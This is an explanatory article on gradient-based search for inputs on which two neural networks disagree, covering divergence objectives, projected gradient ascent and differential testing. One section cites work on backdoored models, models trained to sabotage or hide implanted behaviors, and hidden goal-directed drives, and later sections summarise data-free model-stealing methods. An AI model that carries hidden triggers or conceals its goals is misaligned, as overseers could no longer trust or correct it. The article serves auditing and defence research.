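# Gradient search for inputs that make two neural networks disagree

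## What the search needs and what it is for

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Two networks trained for the same job, such as sorting photographs into categories, usually agree on ordinary inputs even when their weights are very different. Gradient search finds inputs on which they disagree. It starts from some input, computes which small change would push the two outputs further apart, makes that change, and repeats. The method grew out of software testing and research on fooling image classifiers, and most of the direct experiments are still on images. People now also want to use it on language models to catch behavior that one model has and another lacks, but there are few such experiments so far.

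Call the networks $A$ and $B$, let $S$ be the set of allowed inputs, and let $D$ be a number that grows as two outputs move apart. The task is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in S} D(A(x), B(x)).$$

$D$ is the divergence objective, and an input on which the two networks give clearly different outputs is a divergent input. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) define the same maximum as the smallest $\alpha$ such that the two outputs never differ by more than $\alpha$ anywhere in $S$. For small networks, they find this number with a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. Their most realistic test case, a controller for internet traffic, takes 30 numbers as input, while a modest color photograph has about 150,000. Gradient search can handle inputs of that size, but it only gives a lower bound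 on the maximum, which is the divergence at the best $x$ it finds. If the search finds no divergent input, one may still exist.

### A single step

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to one, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. In a language model, the classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

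The gradient of $D$ with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input number. Each entry is the rate at which $D$ changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. An ascent step adds a small positive multiple of this list to the input.

As a toy example, suppose the input has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and there are two classes, car and face. Both networks fix the face logit at 0. Network $A$ computes its car logit as $3x_1 - x_2$, and network $B$ computes its car logit as $-x_1 + 3x_2$. Softmax then gives a car probability of $p = e^z/(e^z + 1)$, where $z$ is the car logit. Let $D = p_A - p_B$.

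At the starting point $(0.5, 0.5)$, both logits equal 1, both networks give car a probability of 0.73, and $D$ is 0. The slope of $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p) = 0.197$, so the gradient of $p_A$ is $0.197 \times (3, -1) = (0.59, -0.20)$. The gradient of $p_B$ is $(-0.20, 0.59)$. The gradient of $D$ is their difference, $(0.79, -0.79)$, so brightening the first pixel and darkening the second increases $D$. A step of size 0.2 moves the input to about $(0.66, 0.34)$, where $A$ gives car a probability of 0.84 and $B$ gives it 0.59. Both networks still classify the input as car, but $D$ has risen to 0.24. A second step, using the gradient at the new point, moves the input to about $(0.79, 0.17)$. The car probabilities are now 0.90 for $A$ and 0.43 for $B$, so $B$ classifies the input as face.

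In a real network, the chain rule carries the same calculation back through every layer. As Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore*, this is close to the computation used in training, except that the search changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. The search therefore needs the weights of both networks, which is called white-box access. A model offered only through a paid interface gives outsiders its outputs but no gradients. The search is also harder for text, because a token can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.16, as a pixel's brightness can.

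### Two networks against each other

Most work on optimized inputs concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that make one network give a wrong answer. An adversarial example is typically an ordinary photograph with a change too faint for a person to notice. The search for one maximizes the network's error $L(A(x), y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. Someone has to supply $y$, and it has to stay correct while the image changes. That is a safe assumption for invisible changes, but it can fail for large ones. Enough editing may turn a picture of a 3 into a 7, and a network that then answers 7 is correct even though $y$ is still 3.

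The divergence objective does not include the true label $y$. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, describe an adversarial example as a special case of a divergent input, in which the second party is an oracle that knows the truth. If another network replaces the oracle, the search needs no labels and can change the input by any amount. When the two classifiers put different classes first for an input with one right answer, their disagreement guarantees only that at least one of them is wrong.

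The disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, and sometimes both are. Golan and colleagues produced images that two classifiers confidently labeled as different digits and that people could not read as any digit. Agreement doesn't prove that the networks are correct either, since a single adversarial example may fool both in the same way, and the search will miss it because $D$ stays low. The search will also find nothing if the two networks assign the same regions of input space to the same classes.

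The condition that there is one right answer also fails for much of what language models do. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* gives an example. When asked for code that computes Fibonacci numbers in logarithmic time, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently chose matrix exponentiation and Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose fast doubling, and both methods are correct.

### Differential testing

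Software engineers faced the labeling problem first. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as the challenge of telling a program's correct behavior from potentially incorrect behavior on a given input. Generating a million test inputs is much easier than working out the right output for each. McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) describes a way around this, developed on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. Testers give the same machine-generated program to several compilers that are supposed to implement the same language. If one gives a different result, it may have a bug, and nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. The bugs found this way included a parser that rejected the legal expression `1==1==1`.

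McKeeman called a difference between two compilers' results only a candidate for a bug. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can differ and both be right. To filter out some of these cases, he reran each program that produced a difference with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the rules of the language.

His generator could not measure whether one test came closer than another to exposing a difference. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) proposed searching deliberately for an input that separates two programs. According to its abstract, the general problem is undecidable (no procedure can settle it for every pair of programs), so the search has to rely on heuristics. The problem is decidable for networks with a fixed-size digital input, because one could in principle try every input, but a 28-by-28 grayscale image already has $256^{784}$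 possibilities. In practice, it helps that most networks, unlike most programs, are differentiable. Pei and colleagues used this to bring differential testing to neural networks, guiding the search with gradients instead of generating inputs blindly.

### Independent pairs and near-copy pairs

McKeeman's tests used comparable compilers rather than versions of the same one. The neural network equivalent is an independent pair, meaning two networks trained separately for the same task, from different random starts and perhaps with different data or architecture. The reason for comparing them is what Amir and colleagues call the Karenina hypothesis, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Correct outputs tend to resemble each other, but there are many ways to be wrong, so separately trained networks should agree mainly where they are right.

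One test of the method used 16 networks trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, identical except for the random seed. All 16 did well on the short track used in training, but 11 scored poorly or middlingly on a longer one. Repeatedly discarding the networks that disagreed most with the rest left three, all among the five that did well on the longer track. This is decent evidence that the method works for small control networks. It is much less clear whether it works as well for large models trained on overlapping data, because shared data can produce shared mistakes.

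With an independent pair, the search can look for bugs or for behavior peculiar to one network. The simplest case of peculiar behavior is a backdoor, where somebody has tampered with training so that a particular trigger in the input produces an answer the attacker chose. According to *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023), a trigger reliably changes the backdoored network's output and has negligible influence on a clean one. An input carrying the trigger therefore makes the two networks disagree, although gradient search isn't guaranteed to find such an input.

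Separately trained language models each have their own peculiarities. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found an internal feature in Qwen that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one in Llama tied to American exceptionalism. They compared the models' internal activations on a large body of text and did not search for inputs, so it is unknown whether a gradient search would have found the same differences.

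A near-copy pair consists of a network and a version derived from it. The search is meant to find side effects of the change that produced the copy. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes a similar practice for software at Google, where engineers run two versions of one program on the same input. One common change to a network is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the network fits on a phone. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) quantized three image classifiers. The copies kept at least 96% of the originals' accuracy but disagreed with them on 6.3% to 8.1% of images. For one classifier, ResNet50, only the original was right on 1,510 images and only the copy on 925, so even in a near-copy pair the original's answer can't simply be taken as correct. A gradient search on the pair could make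 the copy fail on most images while the original still answered correctly.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, has side effects too. Google DeepMind examined a version of the language model Gemma-2-9b that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user is female. Another language model wrote prompts for the original and fine-tuned versions and compared their replies, without using gradients. The comparison showed that the fine-tuned version gave shorter, plainer answers and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations, but it did not reveal the assumption about gender.

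Two independent networks disagree about a great deal, mostly in uninteresting ways, so any interesting disagreements may be hard to find. A network and its near-copy disagree less, and any difference between them comes from the change made to the copy, but the comparison won't reveal any flaw the copy inherited, because both networks have it.

The safety motive extends the backdoor case to behavior that nobody planted. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry about goal-directed behavior that designers never specified and that may not be detectable through a system's stated outputs. An earlier paper on the same proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), holds that a safe predictor should have only one valid probability for each query, since a system with a hidden agenda could choose among several equally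 good answers. Comparing networks adds a further hypothesis, still to be tested. If there is one valid answer, a network with a hidden objective might match its peers on ordinary inputs and depart from them on rare ones, which a search for maximal disagreement might find. Networks with roughly this profile can be built on purpose. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model that sabotage the company's own work and generally behave well elsewhere, and *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to misbehave only on a trigger, with a penalty for departing from the original model otherwise. These examples don't show whether ordinary training produces such networks or whether gradients would expose them. Bengio and colleagues' account of where hidden drives come from also gives a reason for doubt. They trace these drives to imitation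 of human text and to training on human approval. Most language models are trained in both ways, so two of them could share a hidden tendency and never disagree about it.

### Decisions, in order

Anyone running the search has five choices to make, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. The objective. The toy example used a gap between two probabilities. Other choices of $D$ reward other things, such as a confident clash over the top answer or a small shift spread across thousands of tokens.
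2. The allowed inputs. McKeeman found that random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so he built generators at seven levels of quality, the highest producing programs that resembled real ones. The same choice arises between arbitrary pixels and lightly edited photographs, or between any string of tokens and readable prompts. A larger set can only raise the maximum, but it also invites the reply his developers gave: "Nobody would do that."
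3. The search method. Images allow small steps along the gradient, each followed by a correction that keeps the input inside the allowed set. Text calls for swapping whole tokens, with the gradient used to suggest which swaps to try.
4. The budget, meaning how many starting points to use and how many steps to take from each. Gradient ascent climbs whichever hill it starts on, so a single start says little. For language models the bill can be large: *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) notes that an existing method of searching prompts for rare failures requires significant computational resources.
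5. The checks, best settled before any results come in. One is to run the same search on a control pair, two networks believed to be free of the behavior in question, to learn how much disagreement is ordinary. Another is to try the search where the answer is known. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviors that the models do not admit to when asked, and a search that can't find those has little claim to find anything subtler.

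## Choosing the measure of disagreement to maximize

The search is usually meant to find inputs on which the two networks give different answers. Gradients can't optimize for this directly, because a classifier's top answer stays constant as the input changes, except where it jumps to another answer. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Every usable objective is a smooth substitute, and a search can raise the substitute without producing more real disagreement. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved this for the related problem of training a network to agree with a fixed network on one set of data and disagree with it on another. They showed that the smooth objectives in earlier papers could reach their best value without the true measure reaching its own. A corrected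 objective got a larger value of the true measure in almost 80% of the scenarios they tried. The same problem arises when searching over inputs, but their correction would need to be adapted because they optimized a network's weights.

In the formulas below, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the logits that $A$ and $B$ give to class $i$ on the input $x$, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the corresponding probabilities, and $d = v - u$ is the vector of logit differences. Logarithms are natural.

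### Gaps in probability and in logits

The simplest objective is the toy example's probability gap with a weight added:

$$D(x) = A(x)[c] - w\,B(x)[c] = p_c - w\,q_c.$$

$D$ is large when $A$ is confident in class $c$ and $B$ isn't, and it always lies between $-w$ and 1. Hao and colleagues used this objective against quantized image classifiers, with the correct label as $c$, and chose $w = 1$ after trying several weights. In one case, both networks at first classified a photograph of a pineapple correctly, the original with 100.0% confidence and the quantized copy with 98.5%. After the search, the original still classified the image as a pineapple, with 76.1% confidence, while the copy classified it as a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79.2% confidence.

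A large gap doesn't guarantee different answers. If $A$ gives $c$ a probability of 0.95 and $B$ gives it 0.55, $D$ is 0.40, but both networks still answer $c$. The objective also saturates, because softmax becomes very flat once a network is nearly certain. The slope $p(1-p)$ was 0.197 at the start of the toy example, but it is only 0.015 at $p = 0.985$ and 0.0005 at $p = 0.9995$. A search that starts from a photograph both networks recognize, as the pineapple search did, starts where the gradient is weakest.

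Logits don't flatten out in this way, so one alternative is to compare them directly. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, and the squared L2 distance adds up their squares:

$$\|u - v\|_1 = \sum_i |u_i - v_i|, \qquad \|u - v\|_2^2 = \sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2.$$

The L1 distance and the squared distance between the two networks' raw scores both grow with any difference in those scores, and neither has an upper bound. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, while L1 treats many small differences the same as one large difference with the same total.

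Distances between logits can include differences that don't matter. Adding 10 to every logit of $B$ changes none of its probabilities, but if two 1,000-class networks start with equal logits, it raises the L1 distance between them from 0 to 10,000. A search can use all its steps producing such a uniform shift. Subtracting each network's average logit before comparing removes the shift, but irrelevant classes still count. In a language model with 100,000 possible tokens, differences of 0.01 on every token add up to 1,000, far more than a difference of 10 on the one token that matters.

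Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, use the span of $d$, its largest entry minus its smallest, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every entry. They prove that, at the usual softmax temperature of 1, total variation distance (half the sum of $|p_i - q_i|$) is at most $\tanh(\text{span}/4)$ and KL divergence, defined below, is at most $\text{span}^2/8$. A small span therefore guarantees similar probabilities, but a large span doesn't guarantee different ones. For example, if the car logit leads by 20 in $A$ and by 10 in $B$, the span is 10, yet both networks give car a probability above 0.9999. This matters most for independent pairs, because one network may produce larger logits overall than the other.

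### Divergences between whole distributions

KL divergence compares all the probabilities at once, and it has two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is large when $A$ gives non-negligible probability to an output that $B$ gives almost none. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is large in the opposite case. Both ignore uniform shifts in the logits, since they use only probabilities, and both are unbounded, because the logarithm grows without limit as the probability in the denominator approaches zero. This is a problem because a single output that one network produces 1% of the time can dominate the sum if the other network makes it unlikely enough, even when the two networks agree on everything else.

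Whether that is a fault depends on what the search is for. An objective that picks up rare differences suits a search for a harmful answer that $A$ gives once in a hundred samples and $B$ almost never gives, but not a search for inputs on which the networks usually behave differently.

For language models, one can sum the next-token divergences along a fixed text or compare the two models' distributions over whole generated answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) divides the KL divergence by the sum of the two models' entropies, so that positions where both models spread probability over many tokens count for less.

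Jensen–Shannon divergence removes both the direction and the unlimited growth by comparing each network with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\|m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\|m).$$

No entry of $m$ can be less than half the matching entry of $p$ or $q$, so no logarithm in the sum exceeds $\log 2$. JS is therefore at most $\log 2$, about 0.69, and reaches that value only when no output has nonzero probability under both networks. It is high when each network puts most of its probability on a different output. Like the probability gap, it becomes very flat when both networks are nearly certain of the same answer.

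### A confident clash over two classes

None of these objectives lets the searcher choose what each network should answer. The controversiality score of Golan and colleagues does. For two chosen classes $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\min\{A(x)[a],\; 1 - A(x)[b],\; B(x)[b],\; 1 - B(x)[a]\}.$$

The score is high only if $A$ detects $a$ but not $b$, and $B$ detects $b$ but not $a$. It lies between 0 and 1, and Golan and colleagues counted an image as a success if it scored at least 0.75. That threshold rules out near-ties, because the score can't exceed 0.5 if either network gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability.

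With softmax outputs, two of the conditions are redundant. The probabilities sum to one, so $1 - A(x)[b]$ is at least $A(x)[a]$, and the score reduces to $\min\{A(x)[a], B(x)[b]\}$. Golan and colleagues needed all four conditions because they replaced softmax with a separate sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-l})$, for each class. That lets a network detect several classes in one image, or none, as a person might.

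A minimum is awkward to climb, because only the worst-met condition contributes to the gradient. They therefore climbed a smooth version built from logits. Write $l_A(a)$ for $A$'s logit for class $a$, and collect the four conditions in the list $s = (l_A(a), -l_A(b), l_B(b), -l_B(a))$. The minus signs work because one minus the sigmoid of $l$ is the sigmoid of $-l$. The smooth score is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{-\alpha s_i},$$

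where $\alpha$, initially 1, controls how closely it follows the true minimum. Condition $i$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-\alpha s_i}$. Suppose $A$ already classifies the image as intended, with both its entries at 3, and $B$ doesn't, with both its entries at $-2$. Each of $B$'s conditions then gets 49.7% of the weight and each of $A$'s gets 0.3%, so nearly all the effort goes into changing $B$'s output. As $A$'s conditions begin to slip, their weight rises again.

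The logit version has no upper bound, and it assumes that a logit of 3 means about the same in both networks. To make this roughly true for handwritten digits, Golan and colleagues fitted a slope and an intercept to each network's logits on test images, which adjusts each network's confidence without changing its top answers. A harder limitation is that every ordered pair of classes needs its own search, so ten digits require 90 searches and 1,000 classes require 999,000. Golan and colleagues suggest searching only a sample of the pairs. For a language model, one would have to pick the two answers by hand, such as "yes" and "no".

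Three two-class examples show that the objectives rank the same outputs differently. In the left column, both networks classify the input as car, but $A$ gives face a probability of 0.01 and $B$ gives it $10^{-20}$. In the middle column, $A$ gives car a probability of 0.7 and $B$ gives it 0.3. In the right column, both networks give car a probability of almost 1, with the leads of 20 and 10 mentioned above. The probability gap and the controversiality score each use the classes that make them largest.

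| Objective | Rare output | Different answers | Same answer, both certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap, $w = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.00005 |
| L1 on logits, averages removed | 41.5 | 1.7 | 10 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.00005 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.00002 |
| Controversiality score | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.00005 |

Only the middle column shows a disagreement in the ordinary sense. L1 ranks it last. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ ranks it below the rare output, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ would have the same problem if the networks were swapped. The other three objectives rank it first by a wide margin.

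### Why KL stalls when the networks nearly agree

Several papers prefer L1 to KL despite this apparent weakness, because of how the gradient behaves when the networks nearly agree. Near-copy pairs are almost always in this state when the search begins.

Since $p_i = e^{u_i}/Z(u)$ with $Z(u) = \sum_j e^{u_j}$, the logarithm of $p_i$ is $u_i - \log Z(u)$. Putting this and the matching expression for $q_i$ into the definition of KL gives

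$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \log Z(v) - \log Z(u) - \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - u_i).$$

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) identifies this as a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a curved function and a straight approximation that touches it at one point. The function here is $\log Z$, and the approximation touches it at $u$, where the slope of $\log Z$ is $p$. Close to the touching point, such a gap grows with the square of the distance. So for small $d$,

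$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F d,$$

where $F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\log Z$, with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere. It is also the covariance matrix of the one-hot output, a list with a 1 for the class drawn from $p$ and a 0 for every other class. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ has the same approximation, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter as large.

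To get the gradient with respect to the input, let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the logit differences change as each input number changes. Then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{KL} \approx J^\top F d, \qquad \nabla_x \|d\|_1 = J^\top \mathrm{sign}(d).$$

The KL gradient also has a term from the change in $F$, which contains $d$ twice. In a near-copy pair, $d$ is small because the logits are close, and $J$ is small because the networks respond almost identically to a change in the input. The KL gradient is therefore a product of two small quantities. The L1 gradient contains only one of them, $J$, since $\mathrm{sign}(d)$ depends only on whether each difference is positive or negative.

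Suppose there are two classes, with the second logit fixed at 0 in both networks. $A$ gives the first class a probability of 0.5, and $B$'s logit for that class is 0.01 higher than $A$'s. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ with respect to $B$'s logit is $q - p = 0.5025 - 0.5 = 0.0025$. If the logits differ by 1 instead, the gradient is $0.731 - 0.5 = 0.231$, over 90 times larger. The gradient of the L1 distance between the logits has size 1 in both cases. Suppose also that brightening a pixel raises $A$'s logit at a rate of 2 and $B$'s at a rate of 2.02. When the logits are 0.01 apart, the two networks' contributions to the KL gradient nearly cancel, so the gradient for that pixel is only $0.0025 \times 0.02 = 0.00005$. The L1 gradient for the same pixel is 0.02, which is 400 times larger.

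Squared L2 has the same weakness as KL, because its gradient on each logit is proportional to the difference between the two networks' values for that logit. Taking the square root fixes this, since the gradient of the plain L2 distance with respect to the logits always has length 1.

The problem is milder in independent pairs. Even if their logits happen to coincide on some input, the networks still respond differently to changes in it, so $J$ isn't small. But if both networks are nearly certain of the same answer, every entry of $F$ is close to zero, and the KL gradient vanishes even if the logits are far apart.

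When the outputs coincide exactly, $d$ is zero and so is the KL gradient. L1 doesn't help either, because its slope is undefined there. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) deals with the same problem when it compares one network's output on an input $x$ with its output on a slightly changed input $x + r$. At $r = 0$ the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is always zero, and the method uses second-order information instead. Near $r = 0$ the divergence is about $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, so the best small change is along the direction in which the divergence curves most. The method approximates that direction without computing $H$ by taking a tiny step in a random direction, computing the gradient there, and rescaling it. Repeating this improves the estimate, but one round was enough on the benchmarks. When two networks' outputs coincide,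 one can similarly nudge the input at random before computing the first gradient.

### Steps that ignore the size of the gradient

Many searches ignore the gradient's size, so a small KL gradient doesn't hinder them as long as the computer calculates it accurately. On images, a common rule is to move every pixel up or down by the same fixed amount, using only the sign of each gradient entry. Multiplying the gradient by 0.001 doesn't change any signs, so the step is the same. This helps explain how Hao and colleagues could start from saturated outputs, because their steps used only signs. Searches over tokens typically rank candidate replacements, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

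But rounding error can make a sign or a ranking wrong, especially when the gradient is very small. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the values just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart. If the software stores probabilities in this format, the 0.5025 from the example becomes 0.5039, and the computed gradient is more than 50% too large. If the logits had differed by only 0.005, $B$'s probability would have rounded to exactly 0.5 and the gradient would have been zero, so neither taking its sign nor rescaling it would help.

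L1 is also vulnerable, because rounding can flip the sign of a small logit difference. Wu and Xu ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same weights under different software settings and measured how much its logits changed. Two standard ways of computing attention agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit in 32-bit arithmetic. In BF16, their largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the top token changed on 8.0% of prompts. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 produced an average largest difference of 0.28 and changed the top token on 1.0% of prompts.

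A search on two nearly identical language models could easily use up its steps increasing numerical differences of this sort. Wu and Xu's bound allows a KL divergence of up to 0.039 between two runs of the same network whose logits differ by at most 0.28. It makes sense to run both networks in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same software and batch size, and to measure the divergence between two runs of one network before trusting small values.

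### Evidence from model extraction

The best experiments on L1 and KL come from research on stealing networks. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) trained a copy of a target network without any of the target's training data. They trained a third network, the generator, to turn random noise into images on which the copy and the target disagreed, and trained the copy to match the target on those images. They updated the copy five times for each update of the generator. Because they could query the target but not see its weights, they estimated its part of the gradient by changing an image slightly in a random direction and measuring how the output changed.

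They hypothesized that as the copy converges to the target, the KL gradient with respect to the image becomes much smaller than the L1 gradient. Their argument resembles the derivation above, and they concede that a rigorous proof would need further assumptions. Their measurements agree with the hypothesis, since the KL gradient shrank markedly as the copy's accuracy approached the target's, while the L1 gradient shrank more slowly and by less. The copy was also more accurate with L1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it reached 88.1% with L1 and 76.7% with KL, compared with 95.5% for the target. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached 95.2% with L1 and 84.7% with KL, compared with 96.2% for the target.

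The large accuracy gap doesn't isolate the effect of the generator's gradients. Truong and colleagues used the same loss for the generator and the copy, so switching from KL to L1 changed both how the copy learned and which images it saw. The switch also replaced probabilities with logits. In addition, they trained the generator with Adam, an optimizer that scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients and so should already cancel much of a uniform shrinkage.

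The same experiments show how much a uniform shift in the logits can reduce accuracy. The target returned only probabilities, whose logarithms equal the logits minus $\log Z$, an unknown constant that is the same for every class. Truong and colleagues removed the constant by subtracting the average log-probability across classes. This recovered the true logits almost exactly on the three networks they checked, whose logits averaged nearly zero. When they left the constant in, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%, below the result for KL.

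The preference for L1 goes back to *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019), which used a similar adversarial setup with full access to the target's gradients. It compared L1, squared L2, KL, and a mixture of L1 and squared L2 on CIFAR-10, and L1 gave the most accurate copy. *Data-Free Adversarial Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same advantage for networks that classify graphs.

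A later, narrower test also favors L1. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) got 91.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with L1 and 88.40% with KL. They changed only the loss used to train the copy. The generator was trained to produce varied images resembling a set of synthetic ones, not to maximize disagreement. L1 can evidently help the copy learn even when it isn't used to produce the images, which suggests that some of the gap in Truong and colleagues' results had the same cause.

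*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) has the setup closest to a white-box search on two networks. They trained two copies at once and had the generator maximize the L1 distance between their outputs, using exact gradients through both. The copies reached 91.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the generated images were useful for training. But they chose L1 because of Truong and colleagues' results and didn't try KL, so this isn't separate evidence that L1 is better.

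The algebra applies fully to optimizing one input, since it concerns the gradient at a single $x$. The accuracy figures are a weaker guide. In extraction, the copy keeps learning to remove whatever disagreement the generator finds, so the two networks stay close to agreement. In a search, both networks are fixed. Once the input has moved to where they differ, $d$ is no longer small, and the KL gradient recovers unless the softmax is saturated. Each generator update in extraction also averages over many images, and under KL the images on which the networks nearly agree add almost nothing to that average, a distortion that doesn't arise when the search optimizes a single input.

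Extraction also has a different goal from a search for disagreement. It needs images the copy can learn from, and extreme disagreement can interfere with that. Fang and colleagues warn that an unbounded L1 objective can lead the generator to "abnormal" images with wildly different predictions. They propose $\log(1 + \text{L1})$, with L1 averaged over the outputs, whose gradient shrinks as the disagreement grows. They recommend it for labeling every pixel of an image but prefer plain L1 for ordinary classification. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) goes further and switches the disagreement term off as soon as the two networks' top answers differ, because very large disagreements may be outliers. In a search for clear disagreement, inputs only become interesting once the top answers differ.

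### Matching the objective to the search

None of these extraction papers compared L1 with KL for optimizing a single input, so the case for L1 there rests mainly on the derivation. The derivation supports L1 well for the first steps on a near-copy pair, but only weakly afterwards, when L1 may keep rewarding logit differences that barely affect the probabilities. A sensible compromise is to start with L1 and switch to a bounded objective once the outputs have separated. For images, experiments directly support the probability gap on near-copy pairs and the controversiality score on independent pairs. The other matches in the table follow from the formulas, so they are best tried first on a pair with a known difference.

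| Purpose | Kind of pair | Objective | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a copy fail while the original stays correct | Near-copy | $p_c - w\,q_c$, with $c$ the correct label and $A$ the original | Use sign-based steps, because the softmax is usually saturated at the start |
| Get away from a start where the outputs almost coincide | Near-copy | L1 on logits with the averages removed | Nudge the input at random first, and compute in 32-bit arithmetic |
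| Produce a confident clash between two chosen answers | Independent | Smooth controversiality score | Calibrate both networks' logits, and run a separate search for each ordered pair of answers |
| Look for a backdoor in $A$, with $B$ believed clean | Independent | $p_c - w\,q_c$, trying each possible target class $c$ | Start from inputs that neither network assigns to $c$ |
| Find rare outputs of $A$ that $B$ all but rules out | Either | $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ | Check which output contributes most to the sum |
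| Find broad disagreement without favoring either network | Independent | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Use several starting points, because the gradient is weak wherever both networks are sure of the same answer |

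## Searching over images and other continuous inputs

Once the objective is chosen, the search can proceed as in the toy example, with a rule that keeps the input inside the allowed set, a stopping test and fresh starts. The standard method is projected gradient ascent, which the literature calls PGD and usually aims at a single network. With two networks, it runs as follows:

1. Start from an input $x_0$ in $S$ on which the networks agree.
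2. Run both networks on the current input $x_t$, compute $D$, and work back through both of them to get the joint gradient $\nabla_x D$.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$, which for sign-based steps is the amount each pixel moves.
4. Project the result back into $S$. If no pixel may move more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value, this means resetting any pixel that has gone further to the nearest permitted value.
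5. Stop if the top answers differ, or if $D$ has passed a chosen threshold. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.
6. Restart from a different point and keep the best result.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_S\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D(A(x_t), B(x_t)))\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_S$ replaces a point with the nearest point in $S$. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, give the same update for a single network, with the network's error in place of $D$.

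Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 8$. After eight upward steps it reaches 108, and projection keeps it there until its gradient changes sign. The stopping test should use pixel values rounded to whole numbers, as an image file stores them, because rounding can remove a slight disagreement.

Pei and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the networks' top answers differed. This is quick, but it tends to produce inputs just past one network's decision boundary (the border between regions it assigns to different classes), where the disagreement may reflect little more than a near-tie between that network's top two classes. Golan and colleagues continued the search until the score stopped improving.

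### Where to start and what to allow

A natural image is usually the better starting point for finding bugs, because people can tell what it shows, even after a small change. It also removes the need for a label, because if both networks agree on the starting image, their answer can serve as the class $c$ in the probability gap. Hao and colleagues started from unaltered photographs because adding random noise first made a single run less effective.

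To learn what the networks do far from their training data, a search can start from white noise instead. Golan and colleagues did this, and one search took 373 steps to produce an image that one network classified as a 7 and the other as a 3. Pairs of ordinary classifiers mostly produced unreadable images like those described earlier, even when one of the two had also trained on images of things other than digits. Pairing an ordinary classifier with a generative network, which models what images of each digit look like, almost always produced a readable digit, and people classified it as the generative network did. The best generative network kept its advantage when the searches started from real digits, so the conclusion didn't depend on starting from noise.

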